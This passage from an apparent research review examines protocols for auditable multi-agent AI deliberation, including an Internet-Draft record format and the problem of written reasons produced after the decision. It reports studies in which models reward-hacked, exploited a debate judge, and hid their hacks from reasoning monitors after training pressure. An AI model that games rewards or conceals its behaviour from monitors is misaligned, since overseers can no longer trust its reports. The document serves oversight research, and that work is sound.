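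Chang and Chang illustrate this with an invented flood rescue. A prediction program assigns high confidence to a route, but its own measures show that it has little data on such conditions. The system records this conflict, withholds approval and requests a drone observation. It then adds a revised claim without deleting the original and approves a different route. An investigator could later see why the plan changed. Chang and Chang have planned tests of TRACE but not yet run them.

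*Auditable Public Artifacts for Model-Independent Deliberation* (Mashayekhi, 2026) proposes a format specifically for deliberation. Mashayekhi, an independent researcher, published it in August as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is an individual's experimental proposal, not an adopted standard, and will expire in February 2027.

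The draft defines seven types of record: claims, evidence, objections, revisions, decisions, failures and terminations. Each piece of evidence must be labelled as coming from a verified log, an outside source or a model's own analysis, or as a hypothesis. If an agent marks an objection as blocking, no decision can become final, even by majority vote, until the record shows how the group dealt with the objection. This rule is stricter than Prakash's minority reports, which record dissent but do not prevent the decision.

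Every record also has an identifier calculated from its contents, so changing one word changes the identifier. This can reveal later tampering, but it does not show that the original statement was true. A program outside the model has to calculate the identifiers and enforce the rules, because a language model cannot do either reliably. The program does not need access to the model's weights.

The draft does not require anyone to disclose prompts, model names or private reasoning, so companies can more easily exchange records without revealing how their systems work. But a record that omits the prompts and model version could meet the proposed standard and still fail the replay test. Developers would have to store that information separately, at least for authorised auditors.

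The only evidence for the draft is one completed twelve-round exchange, a longer test that stopped in the second round, and some software checks. Mashayekhi states that these results do not establish accuracy, efficiency or security. Others have written related drafts on digitally signed receipts and disclosing uncertainty, so it is too early to know which approach, if any, developers will adopt.

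### Reasons written after the decision

The main argument against all these protocols is that a prompt cannot ensure that the reason a model gives is the one that determined its answer. The model may choose an answer first and then fill in the fields to fit it. Chang and Chang cite earlier experiments in which models' written reasoning misstated what had influenced their answers, and others in which answers stayed the same after researchers shortened or corrupted the reasoning. In another experiment, reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in only a minority of cases.

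Placing the grounds before the answer does not solve this, because the model may already favour an answer when it begins to write. The problem is probably worse in the second round of a debate. Qian found that one model assigned its chosen option about twice the probability once its own answer was in its context, so the grounds it writes later may mostly defend that choice.

Wang and Yang did not test whether changing or removing a ground would change the answer. CARA cannot show this, because agents can agree closely on reasons that had no effect on their answers. Liu and colleagues found that in 93.5% of the written reasoning from a separate set of 539 insomnia cases, the model compared and eliminated candidates one by one. This confirms that the model followed the instructions, but not that the comparisons determined its answers.

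Whether an auditor needs to know if the stated reasons influenced the model depends on the purpose of the audit. Someone checking whether a patient should receive atropine can look up the M2 receptor and judge the recommendation on its merits, so a true and sufficient reason can be useful even if the model added it afterwards. Someone investigating whether a model favours a certain company's drugs needs to know what influenced it, and a record full of true and relevant facts could hide that influence completely.

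Prompted protocols are better suited to checking a decision than to explaining the model's behaviour. They are also more useful when an outsider can quickly verify each reason given for the decision. If the decision depends on judgement, the auditor may have no firm facts to check.

### Whether training would make records more reliable

Training does not necessarily solve this problem. A reward can influence what a model does as well as what it writes, but in debate training the reward usually comes from a judge who reads the written arguments, and Kenton and colleagues' players learned to exploit their judge. Training may therefore make the record more persuasive without making it easier to audit.

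Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

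If the model had used 100 such hacks at the start and 126 at the end, the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. An auditor who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking was declining, when it was increasing and becoming harder to see. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often.

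The evidence applies to debate only by analogy. It comes from a small run, not part of any released model, that penalized a single model for its reasoning instead of rewarding it for winning arguments. Kenton and colleagues avoid this kind of direct pressure by hiding the private reasoning from the judge. But the same weights produce both the reasoning and the public arguments, so training on the arguments could still affect the reasoning.

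A prompt-only protocol leaves the agents' weights unchanged, so it adds no training pressure to produce records that look good. This advantage is limited, because the model's earlier training may already have taught it to write plausible explanations. A developer who tries many prompts and keeps the one reviewers like best is also selecting for records that look good.

Developers can avoid this risk by training the model that audits the record instead of the agents that write it, as Yang and colleagues did with AgentAuditor. The agents' weights can stay fixed, so the agents do not learn to write for the auditor. The risk would return if developers later used the auditor's verdicts to reward the agents.

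### The missing comparison with human auditors

None of the papers by Wang and Yang, Liu and colleagues, Chang and Geng, Chang and Chang, or Mashayekhi reports a controlled study in which people audit transcripts from a prompted protocol and compare them with single-model answers or trained debates. The people in Wang and Yang's study rated how well pairs of explanations matched, but did not look for errors. Carro's participants became more accurate after reading debates, but their task was to choose the true statement, not to work out how a group had reached a decision.

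A study of auditability could use questions with known answers and plant the same errors in each type of record. Researchers would randomly assign each reviewer to one type and give all reviewers the same amount of time to say whether the decision was sound and, if not, where it went wrong. They would count errors found, false alarms and minutes spent. The single model should also be prompted for claims and grounds, because otherwise the study could not separate the benefit of a clearer format from the benefit of debate.
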